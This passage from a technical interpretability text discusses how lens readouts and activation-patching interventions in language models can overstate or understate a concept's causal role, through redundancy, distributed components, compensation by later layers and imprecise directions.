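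On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole vector did, largely because the training rewarded bigger effects. When the researchers trained directions to match the effect of the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared.

Lens directions aren't trained this way, but it would still be useful to compare swapping "spider" for "ant" with copying the whole vector from a matching prompt about ants. If the swap changed the output more, the extra effect would come from the method. Stronger edits make this more likely. Nadaf tried function vectors at up to five times their original size and reported the best setting, and Gurnee and colleagues raised their success from 76 to 101 of 192 trials by doubling the strength of the swap. Vectors changed this much may lie outside the range that later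 layers normally receive. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues in which interventions of this kind activated hidden pathways.

### Edits that change nothing

Suppose a later layer uses the larger of two copies of a number, and both copies are 3. Setting only one to zero leaves the result at 3, so testing each copy separately would suggest that the model doesn't use the number. Changing both copies at once would show that it does.

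Different tokens can hold copies of the same information, or different parts of it. The two reviews in the sentiment example differed in two words. Copying the layer 2 vector at either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word still affected the answer. A single-position patch can therefore underestimate the information's effect without missing it entirely.

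Information can also be spread across components at one position. Wu and colleagues trained directions for the order of the names in GPT-2's layer-8 attention. Patching a direction in the combined output of all the heads produced the intended name about 48 percent of the time. Patching one head at a time never did, and patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20 percent of the time. A similar cause could explain why Qian and Scherrer failed to switch the language with a few sparse features at a layer where whole vectors succeeded.

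Later components can also compensate for an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which normally dormant components became active after earlier ones were removed. If a layer normally adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and a later layer adds 3 extra points when the first is removed, the removal lowers the score by only 1 point.

Holding later values fixed can help explain disagreements between readouts and interventions. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for unspoken intermediate steps without using a lens, then split each one into a readable part, which a few Jacobian lens directions could express, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part gave the predicted answer in 61 percent of trials, although it made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 percent of trials, but only 6 percent when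 they kept the readable directions from changing. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers turning it back into readable form.

An imprecise direction can produce a null result too. If the direction the model uses for a concept has a cosine of 0.3 with the lens's direction, removing the lens's direction leaves 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent, of the concept's strength. The model might then work almost normally even if it depends entirely on the concept.

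### What a word's presence or absence implies

When a word ranks high in a readout, the vector at that layer and position has a component that the lens converts into the word. This shows that related information is decodable there, provided the lens doesn't favour the word regardless of the text. Showing that the model uses the information also requires an edit that changes the answer as predicted. The edit has to be tested on the task in question, since the language-name experiment shows that the same word can matter for one task and not for another.

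A word's absence from the lens readout is stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept if the lens usually shows the word when the concept is present. Suppose the concept is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone checks the readout, and the lens shows the word in 5 percent of cases where the concept is absent.

| How often the lens finds a concept that is present | Chance it is present if the word appears | Chance it is present if the word doesn't appear |
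|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

If a lens detects only 10 percent of the intermediate steps a model represents, a word's absence from the readout barely changes the odds that the model represents it. Researchers can estimate this detection rate on problems with known intermediate steps, but it may not carry over to another task. For example, the Jacobian lens detected line lengths when the question asked for them but missed them when the model only had to break lines. The tuned lens may have an especially low detection rate for intermediate steps, because its training can make it show the answer instead.

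If a word is missing from the readout and editing its direction also changes nothing, the two results aren't independent, because both tests would fail if the lens had the wrong direction for the concept. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with a different concept avoids this problem, and copying the vectors at every position in the layer also covers information stored at other tokens.
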